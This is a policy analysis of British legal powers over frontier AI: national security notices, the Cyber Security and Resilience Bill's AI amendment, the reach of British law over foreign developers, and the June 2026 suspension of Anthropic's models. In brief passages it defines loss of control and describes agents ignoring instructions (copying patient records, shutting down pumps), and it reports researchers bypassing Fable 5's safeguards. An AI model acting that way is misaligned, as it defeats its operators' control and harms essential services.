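A national security notice under section 252 of the Investigatory Powers Act requires a telecommunications operator in the United Kingdom to take whatever steps the Secretary of State considers necessary for national security. *Part 9 Miscellaneous and general provisions* lists some of its possible uses, including "dealing with an emergency". The emergency only has to meet the looser definition in Part 1 of the Civil Contingencies Act.

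The Act's definition of a telecommunications operator is very broad. It includes anyone who controls a telecommunication system, even a private one, that is at least partly in the United Kingdom. A data centre that connects its customers to the internet probably qualifies. An AI developer with a computer network in Britain might also qualify, although it could argue that Parliament did not intend an office network to give the Home Secretary power to manage its research.

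If a court accepted the broad reading, a notice could require a data centre to isolate an AI system, stop running it or preserve its records. It might also require a developer to pause a training run or keep a finished model off the internet. A notice makes the required conduct lawful "for all purposes", so the operator would have a defence against customers who sued over the interruption.

The procedure is slow for an attack that unfolds in hours. The minister must consult the company and consider the likely cost, the number of users and whether compliance is technically feasible. A Judicial Commissioner, a senior judge who oversees surveillance powers, must approve the decision before the minister can give the notice. Section 252 has no exception for urgent cases. The company can also ask the government to review the notice, and usually does not have to comply with the disputed part until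 the review ends. The Home Office's *Notices regime* (2025) introduces a code of practice that covers these reviews.

Ministers could shorten the consultation to a telephone call and ask a commissioner to decide the same evening. A cooperative data centre operator might then act at once because it would have legal protection. A developer that wanted to keep its model running could delay complying by asking for a review. If it still refused after the review, ministers would need a court injunction, and for this kind of notice they can get one only against a person in the United Kingdom.

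Ministers' use of these notices is secret, because a company that receives one is not allowed to reveal that it exists. In February 2025, newspapers reported that the government had used a related power, the technical capability notice, to order Apple to provide access to encrypted data. Such a notice requires a company to maintain the means to help with surveillance. Apple withdrew its strongest encryption option from British customers later that month.

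Secrecy is reasonable for an order that helps the intelligence services, but it would be a poor way to deal with a dangerous AI model, because hospitals and banks using it would need to know that something was wrong. The Secretary of State could solve this problem by permitting disclosure of the notice, but the Act does not require ministers to tell Parliament. A notice can last two years and ministers can renew it, whereas emergency regulations end after 30 days.

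### What these laws reach

Most of these powers let ministers act on things around a model, such as the electricity a data centre uses, the cables that connect it, the sale of a company or the content people see on a website. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would add powers to direct certain organisations. It is much harder to find a power over how a developer trains a model, how it uses the model internally or when it releases the model.

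National security notices are the clearest exception, since they could in principle control what a company does with its own computers. An order under the investment Act might delay a release, and a direction under the Energy Act could stop training during a power shortage. But ministers would be relying on an untested reading of the law to use the first two powers, and on an unrelated emergency to use the third. A developer with good lawyers would have many grounds for a challenge, and its model would stay online during the dispute.

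None of these powers would clearly help AISI if a developer refused a test a month before launch. If there was a deal, ministers could demand information about it under the investment Act, but that would not let AISI's staff try to defeat the model's safeguards. A refusal is also poor evidence of a threat to national security, and AISI may need to test the model to find out whether there is one.

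Goodwin's *UK National Security and Investment Regime* (2026) reported that the government's proposed reforms to the investment Act would require fewer AI companies and more data centres to notify ministers of deals.

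## What the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill adds

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is the closest Britain came to legislating on frontier AI in 2026. It would let ministers order power companies, data centres and other vital organisations to protect their computer systems. In October the government proposed extending it to some AI risks. Unlike the frontier AI bill, which would have focused on developers, this bill focuses on essential services and affects an AI developer mainly when one of those services depends on its model.

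Ministers introduced the bill on 12 November 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025). It updates 2018 regulations that require operators in energy, transport, health, drinking water and digital infrastructure to manage risks to their systems and report serious incidents.

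### Whom the bill regulates

The bill adds several kinds of company to the 2018 rules. At the Lords second reading in July 2026, the minister said that data centres hold everything from NHS patient records to financial systems, so the larger ones would count as essential services. The bill also covers large load controllers, which manage big flows of electricity to or from smart appliances, and managed service providers, which run other organisations' IT. According to Westminster Brief, the minister said managed service providers were an increasingly attractive way in for attackers because they have deep access to their customers' systems.

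The thresholds in this table are those in the bill as introduced.

| Who is regulated | Threshold | Regulator | Possible link to a frontier AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators of essential services, such as energy and health | Varies by sector | The sector's regulator | The operator uses the developer's model |
| Data centres | 1 megawatt of computing, or 10 if a company runs the centre only for itself | Ofcom | The centre trains or runs the model |
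| Large load controllers | 300 megawatts under control | The energy regulator | The controller uses AI to manage demand |
| Cloud services, search engines and online marketplaces | Medium and large firms | Information Commissioner | The same company sells cloud services and AI |
| Managed service providers | Medium and large firms | Information Commissioner | The developer's AI agent runs a customer's IT |
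| Critical suppliers | None; a regulator designates them | The regulator of the customer's sector | An essential service depends on the model |

Some frontier developers therefore already have obligations under the 2018 rules. Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell cloud computing in Britain and must keep those services secure. But this duty covers the cloud service, and a model could behave dangerously without any fault in the computers that run it. A developer that built its own large data centre in Britain would have to secure its systems, but would not have to show that a model trained there was safe.

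It was less clear whether a chatbot counted as a regulated digital service. In August Baroness Kidron proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the definition, alongside search engines. She explained in a statement published by UK Parliament that she wanted to find out whether the bill already covered large language models and chatbots. A chatbot that searches the web might count as a search engine, but one that only writes code probably would not.

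Critical suppliers are the most important group for AI. Under the bill as introduced, a regulator may designate a company as a critical supplier if it meets four tests:

- it supplies goods or services directly to an organisation that the rules already cover;
- it relies on computer systems to do so;
- an incident affecting those systems could disrupt the customer's service;
- the disruption would probably have a significant impact on the economy or on daily life in at least part of the country.

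A critical supplier does not have to be large. When MPs examined the bill in February 2026, one argued that what a company provides can matter more than its size, citing the disruption caused by problems at Cloudflare and Salesforce (Parallel Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting) Debate*, 2026). A small AI company whose model dispatched ambulances could therefore be a critical supplier, while a much larger one that helped hospital managers write emails might not be.

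### Reporting and ordinary fines

An organisation covered by the bill would have to send its regulator a first warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, and a fuller report within 72 hours. The National Cyber Security Centre would get a copy. Technology providers would also have to tell customers about serious incidents. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) warned that providers would need reliable ways to do this while their systems were disrupted.

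For the most serious breaches, a regulator can impose a fine of up to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with £30 billion in annual sales could be fined up to £1.2 billion.

These duties depend on someone recognising that an incident has occurred and knowing who should report it. In February the Conservative MP Lincoln Jopp asked whether a hospital would have to report an incident at its managed service provider, or whether the provider's report would be enough. AI adds another company, the developer. If an agent inside the provider's software began copying patient records, the hospital might notice only a slow computer, and the provider only an unusual number of requests. The developer might be the only one able to tell that the agent had ignored its instructions. As introduced, however, the bill required nothing of the developer unless a regulator had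 designated it or it belonged to another regulated group.

### How national security directions work

The bill would also let a minister give a direction, a legally binding order to a named organisation. The minister could do this when someone had compromised, or might compromise, the computer systems behind an essential service and this put national security at risk. The direction would have to be proportionate and necessary for national security. The minister could direct any organisation the rules cover, including a designated critical supplier, and could also direct the regulators. When the government introduced the bill, it said it might, for example, order closer monitoring or the isolation of high-risk systems.

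The maximum penalty for disobeying was £17 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. This was much higher than the ordinary fine, and the 10% share was the same as under the Communications Act.

Such a direction could be useful in an AI emergency. If an AI system were attacking hospitals from a British data centre, a minister could direct the data centre to isolate the system and the hospitals to disconnect from it. The minister could do this without declaring an emergency under the Civil Contingencies Act or appointing 12 regional and national coordinators. The power would be much less useful against a dangerous model that its developer was about to release, because an unreleased model usually has no connection to an essential service and the developer might not be a regulated company.

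Parliament might not find out about a direction. Ministers would normally have to lay a copy before both Houses, but not if publication would harm national security. In February the Conservative science spokesman, Ben Spencer, read MPs a written assurance from the government that "alternative options are available for scrutiny" in such cases. He objected that this was weaker than a promise of scrutiny, and asked Kanishka Narayan to clarify his earlier remarks (Parallel Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate*, 2026). Spencer's objection seems right, because a committee that can ask about secret directions is useful only if ministers have to tell it that the directions exist.

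In August the government proposed widening these powers. Woollacott (2026) reported in *UK gov floats new essential services measures in Cyber Security and Resilience* that the changes could include banning essential services from buying from risky vendors. The ban could apply to an AI developer as easily as to a maker of network equipment, and ministers could enforce it entirely within Britain.

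Baroness Lloyd of Effra, the minister in charge of the bill in the Lords, also proposed rewording its opening summary to say that directions would be available "in particular circumstances involving a risk to national security interests". The same UK Parliament list of amendments removed a reference to the powers of "the Secretary of State", probably because Andy Burnham had moved responsibility for this work to the Cabinet Office, which a Secretary of State does not always run. In an emergency, it would matter whether the minister giving the order was the one named in the Act.

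### Why ministers first left AI developers out

MPs had raised AI incidents with the government long before October. On 5 February Spencer proposed that incident reports should state whether an autonomous or adaptive machine-learning system had failed in a way not previously seen in that sector. His amendment, in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026), also covered failures whose effects had been prevented or reduced, so regulators would have learned of some near misses.

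The government preferred to rely on the general rules. When an MP asked in March whether the reporting criteria would capture new kinds of failure by such systems, Narayan replied that the bill would make essential services report more kinds of harmful cyber incident. The answer, on Parallel Parliament, made reporting depend on whether an incident met the reporting threshold and included no separate test for AI.

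One advantage of that approach is that a hospital must report the loss of its records whether a criminal, a faulty update or an AI agent caused it, and staff do not need to identify the cause first. Another is that it avoids arguments about what counts as AI. But it misses failures that happened to do no harm, which Spencer wanted regulators to hear about.

In the Grand Committee, which sat on 1 and 3 September, peers pressed ministers to go further, but ministers refused to bring AI developers into the bill's scope. Ministers could still bring some of them in through secondary legislation, if they could show that the developers provided something essential. The bill lets ministers add new sectors later and gives them a general power to make regulations on the security of essential systems. Alex Sobel's shutdown clause would have used the general power.

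On 4 September, Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill as govt weighs extra* that ministers were already exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. Howse also reported that the government had widened the information that companies must consider when deciding whether to report an incident. The government could consistently support access restrictions while opposing a general regime for developers, because a restriction could bind a British power company without binding the developer.

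### What changed in the autumn

Four days after the Grand Committee's second sitting, Narayan told Parliament about the summer's incidents with AI agents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI. In each case, Narayan said, people had given the agent a task and left it to work for hours or days, and the agent alone had decided how to do it. An essential service that used such an agent could follow every rule about passwords and software updates and still have an incident.

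On 12 October Narayan told Parliament that the government was considering how the bill could deal better with "AI cyber and loss of control risks". Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop or correct it. His examples were identifying and reporting near misses, reducing AI-driven risk across organisations, and ensuring that AI incidents are properly investigated so that others can learn from them. The first closely resembled what Spencer had proposed eight months earlier.

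On 12 October, Narayan promised to consider proposals with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators who would have to carry them out. The government tabled its amendment a week later, on 19 October. It may have consulted some of these people privately beforehand, but anyone who first heard of the plan on 12 October had very little time to respond.

AISI's temporary loss of early access to American models in September probably also influenced ministers, although they have not said so. It gave them a reason to want some legal power, even a limited one. The policy change also came during a rise in AI-assisted cyber attacks.

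### What the October amendment would do

The two main accounts of the amendment give very different impressions of it. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the government presented it as a way to understand how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Secondary legislation and a consultation with industry would follow.

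Smith described a much broader power that would give the government very wide discretion to inspect AI companies, test their platforms and require developers to test their own models, wherever in the world the companies are based. She said the government could sanction any company that refused.

Both accounts could be accurate, because the government was describing the purpose and Smith was describing the means. Suppose an AI agent that manages a water company's pumps shuts several down against its instructions. The water company can supply a log of what happened to the pumps, but to find out why the agent shut them down, investigators may need the developer's records, interviews with its engineers and repeated tests of the same model. Without a power to obtain these, they would depend on the developer's explanation. For the same reason, air accident investigators can examine the aircraft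 as well as question the airline.

The amendment's effect would depend largely on when officials could use these powers. It would create something close to an accident investigator if they could inspect and test only after an incident at an essential service, but a safety regulator for part of the AI industry if they could act whenever a model might cause an incident. One of Narayan's examples, investigating incidents, fits the narrower version, while another, reducing AI-driven risk across organisations, would be hard to do without acting beforehand.

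Ministers would settle much of this in secondary legislation, including which events count as AI incidents, how close a near miss has to be to count, who carries out the tests and what happens to a developer that refuses. They could choose AISI to do the testing, though developers would then be less candid with it. Smith is right that the amendment leaves ministers a lot of discretion. They could only ask a few developers for records after a serious failure, or they could create most of a licensing system.

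The government also proposed limiting which countries could receive information collected under the bill. Telecompaper listed the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. British officials could therefore share an incident report about an American model with the US government, but not with Japan, South Korea or China. The limit makes sense for sensitive details about British power stations, but Burnham's G20 plan may need a way to share some lessons more widely.

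### Whether using a model brings its developer into scope

Smith said that if, for example, an energy company or data centre used an AI model, or a product built on an open-weight model, the bill could cover both the model and its developer as a critical supplier. She is right that it could, but this would not be automatic under the tests in the bill as introduced.

An energy company might use an OpenAI model to summarise meetings. OpenAI would be a supplier, but a failure would be very unlikely to disrupt the power supply, so the regulator would have no grounds to designate it. If the company bought the model through Microsoft's cloud, its direct supplier would probably be Microsoft. If its engineers downloaded an open-weight model, the company might have no dealings with the developer, and it would be hard to argue that the developer supplied it directly. The case for designation would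 be strong only if the company relied on the model to balance the grid and could not replace it quickly.

The October amendment may have been intended to avoid some of these limits, since a power confined to designated suppliers would not cover many of the developers whose models cause problems. The Explanatory Notes of November 2025 don't show whether it was, because they describe a bill without the AI clause. If the amendment lets officials approach any developer whose model was involved in an incident, Smith's reading is roughly right. If officials must first designate the developer, the power is considerably narrower and the developer would get a chance to object.

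The amendment would make little difference if a developer refused to let AISI test a model a month before launch. No essential service would be using the model yet, so there would be no incident to investigate. It might matter more if the developer was already a critical supplier because of an older model. A regulator could argue that it needed to see the replacement before hospitals or power companies switched to it. This would in effect be a pre-release test, but only for a small number of companies.

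This possibility is awkward for Jonathan Reynolds. Seven weeks after his own government tabled the amendment, he opposed compulsory testing before release. His view is compatible with the amendment if officials can require tests only after something has gone wrong, or only of models that essential services use. But if the power is as broad as Smith described, ministers were asking Parliament for something that Reynolds argued would be counterproductive.

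### How much scrutiny the amendment had

Smith's complaint about timing is easier to judge. The government tabled the AI amendment 11 months after the bill entered Parliament, too late for MPs or peers to consider it in the earlier debates. According to Parliament's page on the bill, MPs held the second reading on 6 January 2026, examined the bill in committee in February, and completed report stage and third reading, both on 16 June. The Lords debated the bill's general principles on 14 July.

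Two Lords committees that examine the powers in bills had also published their reports, the Constitution Committee on 1 July and the Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee, which checks whether a bill leaves too much to ministers, on 21 July. The Delegated Powers Committee had already objected to a much smaller power, which let ministers use regulations to change what official reviews of the cyber rules must cover. Lord Clement-Jones tabled an amendment to remove that power, according to UK Parliament. The committee would presumably also have questioned a power to inspect foreign AI companies.

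The Lords report stage was due on Monday 26 October, a week after the government tabled the clause. Two days before the report stage, Smith wrote that it was likely to be the only real chance for either House to scrutinise the clause. That was a little too pessimistic, because the Lords can make limited changes at third reading and MPs have to consider everything the Lords add. But MPs usually deal with Lords amendments in a single short debate covering dozens of changes, and they do not hear expert evidence as they do in committee.

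Later scrutiny will only partly make up for this. Companies can influence the regulations through the promised consultation, but Parliament will have almost no power to amend them. If ministers put incident reporting and compulsory testing in the same set of regulations, an MP who supports the first and opposes the second could not vote for one without the other.

The government had a reasonable excuse for some of the delay, since the summer's incidents happened after the bill had left the Commons. Responding to them with a separate bill would have allowed a full set of debates but taken much longer. As a compromise, Parliament could have passed the power to collect incident reports at once and required ministers to return with a new bill before inspecting or testing a developer's models.

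### Where the bill stands

The clause was very probably among the changes that reached the Commons. The government published a factsheet on the AI provisions on 3 November, eight days after report stage was due to begin, and would probably not have done so if peers had rejected them. Peers also seldom vote down an amendment that adds something the opposition parties have been asking for.

MPs considered the Lords amendments on 24 November. Four days later, the bill was still going through Parliament and had not received royal assent, according to Business Quarter. The two Houses can take a day to agree on the final wording or, as with the data bill of 2025, several weeks.

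The AI provisions would take effect some time after royal assent, because ministers first have to consult industry and write the regulations, and regulators have to decide which suppliers to designate. A consultation alone commonly takes two or three months. Even if the bill became law before Christmas, a developer would be unlikely to face any new duty under the AI clause before the second half of 2027. The national security directions could start sooner, because they depend less on detailed regulations, but ministers would still have to bring that part of the Act into force.

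## Whether British law can reach foreign models, and at what cost

Ministers who oppose a frontier AI law say that one country cannot control models built elsewhere, and that Britain could lose access to those models if it tried. Yet in October the same government proposed powers to inspect and test AI developers anywhere in the world. British laws on data protection and online safety already apply to foreign companies, and their responses give some indication of how a frontier law would work.

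### Making a law and enforcing it

Parliament may make laws about what people do in other countries. The constitutional lawyer Ivor Jennings gave the example of an Act banning smoking in the streets of Paris. The Act would be valid, but the French police would ignore it, and so would any smoker who never came to Britain. A law on frontier AI could cover developers in California, but it would have to say so clearly, because British courts otherwise presume that an Act does not apply abroad. Its effect would depend on what those developers had to lose in Britain.

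This matters most for fines, because American courts generally refuse to collect another government's penalties, although they often enforce foreign judgments over ordinary debts. A British regulator would have to take the money from whatever the developer owned or earned in Britain.

Even the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which wants a law, described the firms that develop most of the strongest models as "outwith the UK's jurisdictional reach". Its chair, Liam Byrne, says Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain, according to Constantin. The two statements are compatible if the committee was referring to the companies and Byrne to their sales in Britain. For example, Britain can forbid a British hospital to buy a model that AISI has not tested, even though it cannot send inspectors into a laboratory in San Francisco.

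### A developer with staff in Britain

Google DeepMind is based in London, and its American parent has owned it since 2014. Fortune (2025) counted it among Europe's innovators, whereas Smith wrote that Britain has no general-purpose AI developer of its own. Many of the people who build Google's models work within the jurisdiction of British courts, which is the important fact for a regulator.

A frontier law would be strongest against a company based in Britain. A court could order the company to give AISI access to a model and punish its directors for contempt if they refused. A regulator could search its offices and collect fines from its British assets. OpenAI and Anthropic also have London offices, and Parliament could make a senior manager there personally responsible for answering the regulator's questions. The Online Safety Act already allows the prosecution of some senior managers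 whose companies withhold information from Ofcom.

However, the people in London may not control the model. Its weights may be on computers in the United States, and executives in California may decide when to release it. The American order of June 2026 barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from two of the company's models. A British manager at Anthropic could not lawfully have given AISI access to Fable 5 that month, even if a British Act had required it. Prosecuting that manager would not have got AISI access, and it would have discouraged AI companies from hiring in London.

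Google would find it harder to leave Britain than a company with only a sales team there, because moving a large laboratory takes years and some of its scientists would refuse to go. A law that relied on local staff would therefore put the most pressure on the company that had invested most in Britain, and give companies a reason to invest less.

### A foreign model sold to British users

Byrne's argument applies best to sales. An Act could make a test by AISI a condition of selling a model in Britain, with fines for developers that ignored it. It could also stop British businesses from paying those developers and order internet providers to block them. Banning banks and hospitals from using an untested model would be simpler, because it would require nothing from the developer. The government could also require the test in its own contracts, probably without an Act. But Britain has only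 about 3% of the world economy, so a developer could survive losing all its British customers.

Foreign companies have responded differently to the Online Safety Act. In July 2025 the American companies Reddit, Discord and Bluesky introduced age checks for British users, as the Act required. 4chan, an American message board with no staff in Britain, ignored a request for information from Ofcom. Ofcom fined it £20,000 that October, but 4chan, which had already sued Ofcom in an American court, refused to pay. Ofcom could not make 4chan comply, though it could still ask a British court to have the site blocked.

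The Information Commissioner has had similar trouble applying data protection law to a foreign AI company. In 2022 the Commissioner fined Clearview AI about £7.5 million for collecting photographs of people in Britain from the internet to build a facial recognition service. Clearview is American and sold the service to police forces and other agencies abroad, so it argued that British law did not apply. A tribunal agreed in 2023. In October 2025, more than three years after the fine, a higher tribunal ruled that the law did apply and sent the case back. A frontier Act could shorten such disputes by defining its reach precisely, but a developer could still spend years appealing on other points.

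Some companies respond to British regulation by withdrawing from the country. In September 2025 the image-sharing site Imgur blocked British users after the Information Commissioner told its American owner that he intended to fine it over its handling of children's data. Jonathan Reynolds fears that an AI law would lead companies to do the same.

A frontier developer with large British customers will probably respond more like Reddit than like 4chan or Imgur, because it has revenue to protect. But Britain needs frontier models more than an image-sharing site. If hospitals depend on a model, its developer may not believe a threat to block it. The threat would be more credible if the regulator could stop sales to new customers first and leave existing services running.

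### A foreign model in a British data centre

When a foreign model runs in Britain, British law can reach both the computers and the company operating them. A law could require data centre operators to check who their customers are, report very large training runs and refuse to host models that had not passed a required test. An operator that broke these rules could lose the right to run its business, and officials could enter its data centres.

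The law could stop the model more easily than it could let anyone examine it, because developers encrypt valuable weights and may keep the keys in another country. A company that disliked the rules could serve its British customers from Ireland with little loss of speed. Strict rules on hosting, without matching rules on sales, might therefore drive the computers out of Britain while people in Britain continued to use the models.

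The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) summarises a white paper by Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski, who argue separately that Britain should run frontier AI locally as protection against a "foreign kill switch". They consider this more realistic than building a British rival to the American and Chinese models.

Local computers alone would not give that protection. They would not have helped against the June order, which restricted who could use Fable 5 wherever it ran. Anthropic later had to restore the model on the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as on its own, so customers who rented it through those companies had lost it too. A hospital would be safer if it held its own copy of the weights and had a right to keep running it, but few developers would agree to that, because anyone who stole the copy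 would have the whole model. Woodward and Rogoyski also recommend that Britain negotiate guarantees of access with other governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. Such guarantees would address the risk more directly.

### Files that people have already downloaded

Open-weight models are the clearest limit on any national law. Once a Chinese developer has published a model, Britain can do little to the developer and cannot retrieve the copies. It could order download sites to block British visitors, but people could still get the files by using a VPN or copying them from each other.

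British law could still control how organisations in the UK use open-weight models. A regulator could forbid power companies to connect one to the grid until AISI had tested it. AISI would not need the developer's permission, because it can download the model like anyone else. Parliament could also legislate to punish people who use such models to cause harm, but the police would have to find them first, and many would be abroad.

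A licence, like a national ban, can end up restricting only those who obey it. In 2024 Meta published Llama 3.2 models that could interpret images, but its licence gave no rights to people or companies based in the European Union. A firm in Paris that respected the licence had to do without these models, though a criminal there could still download the files.

In June 2026 Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, said that open-source models might be only five to seven months behind the best closed ones (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*). If that is right, a dangerous ability that AISI finds in a closed American model in June could be available to anyone in an open model by Christmas. A British law could delay the closed model's sale in Britain but do very little about the open one.

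This weakens the case for a law meant mainly to keep dangerous capabilities out of Britain, but it strengthens the case for early testing, because half a year's warning would let hospitals and banks fix weaknesses that an open model might later exploit. A law that secured such tests would be worth having even if it never stopped a release. But if the law caused American developers to stop cooperating, Britain would lose the warning and still face the open models.

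Open-weight models could also serve as a reserve if Britain lost access to American models. But according to the University of Surrey paper, the United States has reportedly considered restricting its own use of Chinese open models. If it asked its allies to do the same, it would have influence over both Britain's main supply of AI and the reserve.

### How often developers have held models back

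The best evidence on the drawbacks of applying British law to foreign models is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. GovAI collected 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It compared when each became available in the United States, the EU and the UK, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for any delay.

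| | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Releases delayed or withheld, compared with the US | 7% | 11% |
| The same for Meta alone | About 15% | About 26% |
| Longest wait for the top-ranked model of the time | None | 71 days, for the web version of Claude 3 Opus |
| Public releases delayed or withheld, January to May 2026 | None | None |

The British figure amounts to about 26 releases in eight years, and delays became less common over time. None of the delays affected the model that ranked highest at the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests. Even the EU's 71-day wait for Claude 3 Opus applied only to the web version, and software developers there could use the model as soon as Americans could.

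GovAI found 68 delays and non-releases across the two markets and tentatively attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation. In nine other cases the main reason appeared to be practical, such as a shortage of computing power or limited language support. The main regulatory obstacle was data protection law, especially its rules on training models with personal data. Products that handled images, sound or live video had more difficulty than text products. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) emphasised that GovAI had found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act caused delays.

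Several well-known cases fit this pattern. In June 2024 Meta paused its plan to train AI on British users' public posts after the Information Commissioner raised concerns, then went ahead that September after making it easier to object. OpenAI launched its video generator Sora in the United States in December 2024 but did not offer it in Britain or the EU until the end of February 2025. Fortune blamed the delay on European regulation.

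How a law is enforced seems to matter as much as how it is worded. Britain kept the EU's data protection rules almost unchanged after Brexit, yet fewer AI releases were delayed there. GovAI thought this was probably because EU authorities enforced the rules more aggressively and took longer to explain how they applied to AI. Google released its chatbot Bard in Britain in March 2023, on the same day as in the United States, but not in the EU until July, after the Irish regulator had asked for more information about privacy. A British law on frontier models would probably cause fewer delays if it came with clear guidance from the start.

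### What the figures mean for a testing law

The study supports Reynolds on one point, that developers sometimes hold models back from Britain because of regulation. It also shows that they have rarely done so, even under a law with large penalties. Breaching British data protection law can bring a fine of up to £17.5 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, yet the four developers released 93% of their models in Britain without delay.

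Data protection is an imperfect comparison for compulsory testing. If a regulator objects to the data used to train a model, the developer may have to retrain it or leave out a feature. A test before release may take only some staff time and a few weeks, and AISI has already done such tests on several models. But the result could lead a regulator to stop the launch, and developers might take that risk more seriously than a privacy complaint.

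In the headline percentages, a short delay to a minor model also counts as much as the complete absence of a major one. The sample leaves out xAI and the Chinese developers, whose attitude to British rules may differ from Google's. The judgements about causes rely on public information, and a company whose product is not ready may prefer to blame a regulator.

Smith used the 7% figure to argue that regulatory friction was "already delaying British access to frontier models". That overstates the current problem, because the figure covers eight years and GovAI found no delayed public releases in the first five months of 2026. But by then developers were offering some of their strongest models only to selected organisations, and the count of public releases does not show whether these included British ones. It also does not show whether AISI got access before launch, which AISI could lose even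 while British customers kept using the product.

The EU's AI Act would be a closer comparison. Its rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. It can now demand access to a model to evaluate it, and can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. GovAI's data stop in May 2026, before enforcement began. If developers keep releasing their best models in the EU and the United States at the same time, it will be hard to argue that a similar British law would drive them away. But Britain is a smaller market than the EU, so developers might accept such rules in the EU and not in Britain.

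### What companies have said

Developers' public statements are more favourable to regulation than the ministers' warning implies. In June 2026, while complaining about the American order, Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government "should have the ability to block unsafe deployments" through a transparent and fair statutory process based on technical facts. Later that month, the company said it wanted rules on testing and on fixing weak safeguards to be "codified in strong regulation" that applied equally to all frontier developers.

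Anthropic was writing mainly about its own government, so this does not commit it to supporting a British law. A company can want one strong regulator at home and still resist a separate test in every country where it sells. Two months later, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI access first. IT Pro, citing the Financial Times, reported that British officials worried this was part of a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies.

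Threats to leave are also unreliable evidence. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. Within days he said it had no plans to leave. In July 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to follow the EU's code of practice for the Act, which calls for outside evaluation of the riskiest models, with some exceptions. Meta refused to sign the code but kept doing business in Europe.

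No frontier developer appears to have said publicly that it would withdraw from Britain over compulsory testing. One might still withdraw, but ministers have not named any company that has privately told them it would.

### How Britain lost two models in June 2026

The largest interruption to Britain's supply of frontier AI came from the United States. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted organisations for cyber defence. Anthropic said AISI and other bodies had spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

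Three days later, at 10.21pm British time, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the US Commerce Department had used its national security export controls. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, says the order came in a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and suggests that more such interventions might follow.

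Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Defense One (2026) reported that parts of the National Security Agency, America's electronic spying agency, were among those cut off from Mythos 5. The University of Surrey noted that lawyers considered the episode the first use of export controls on a live AI service.

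The cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software weaknesses despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a weakness. Anthropic found in tests that older and weaker models could do the same. It nevertheless trained a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also rejected more harmless requests.

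The US government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. British users had been without it for a little over 18 days. Some American organisations were approved to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, including more than 100 companies and federal agencies, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gave no date for restoring access to its trusted partners abroad, which the company was still discussing with the US government on 30 June. British organisations that used Mythos 5 for cyber defence may therefore have waited longer than ordinary users of Fable 5.

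In the same announcement, Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to important new models, staff to help with testing, and computing power for government research. The company had already worked with American testers for nearly two years, so the order was not the only reason for these promises. But the US government could stop Anthropic's newest products with one letter, and Britain has no comparable power over a developer whose laboratory and model weights are in the United States.

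### Whether access depends on British law

American decisions had affected Britain's access before June. In May the governor of the Bank of England, Andrew Bailey, said that British banks still could not use Mythos to check their systems, six weeks after the model first caused alarm. Anthropic was willing to share it on a trial basis, but Bailey thought this had been "somewhat caught up in the process with the US administration", according to iTnews' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model*. The German broadcaster DW reported that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. GovAI's researchers concluded that American security concerns might now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation.

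Britain had no frontier AI law during any of these episodes, so declining to legislate does not secure access. Passing a law could still worsen access, because an American official deciding which allies get a model first might favour those that do not regulate American companies. No public evidence shows that Washington has decided British access on this basis. Ministers who negotiated with the US government in the autumn may know more, and their warning would be more convincing if they said whether an American official had ever linked access to British legislation.

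The risk also depends on what the law demands. A duty to report serious incidents would give a developer little reason to abandon its British customers. A duty to submit models before release is riskier, since the White House has already asked companies to let American officials test first. Parliament could reduce that conflict by giving AISI a right to test a model before it goes on sale in Britain, while leaving the developer free to launch in the United States at any time. Britain might then get some models a few weeks late. The delay would hardly matter to a hospital using AI to write letters, but it could matter a great deal to a bank trying to fix a weakness in its software before an attacker found it. An Act could therefore let vetted cyber defenders use a new model while AISI was still testing it.

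## How a fast AI incident would be handled today

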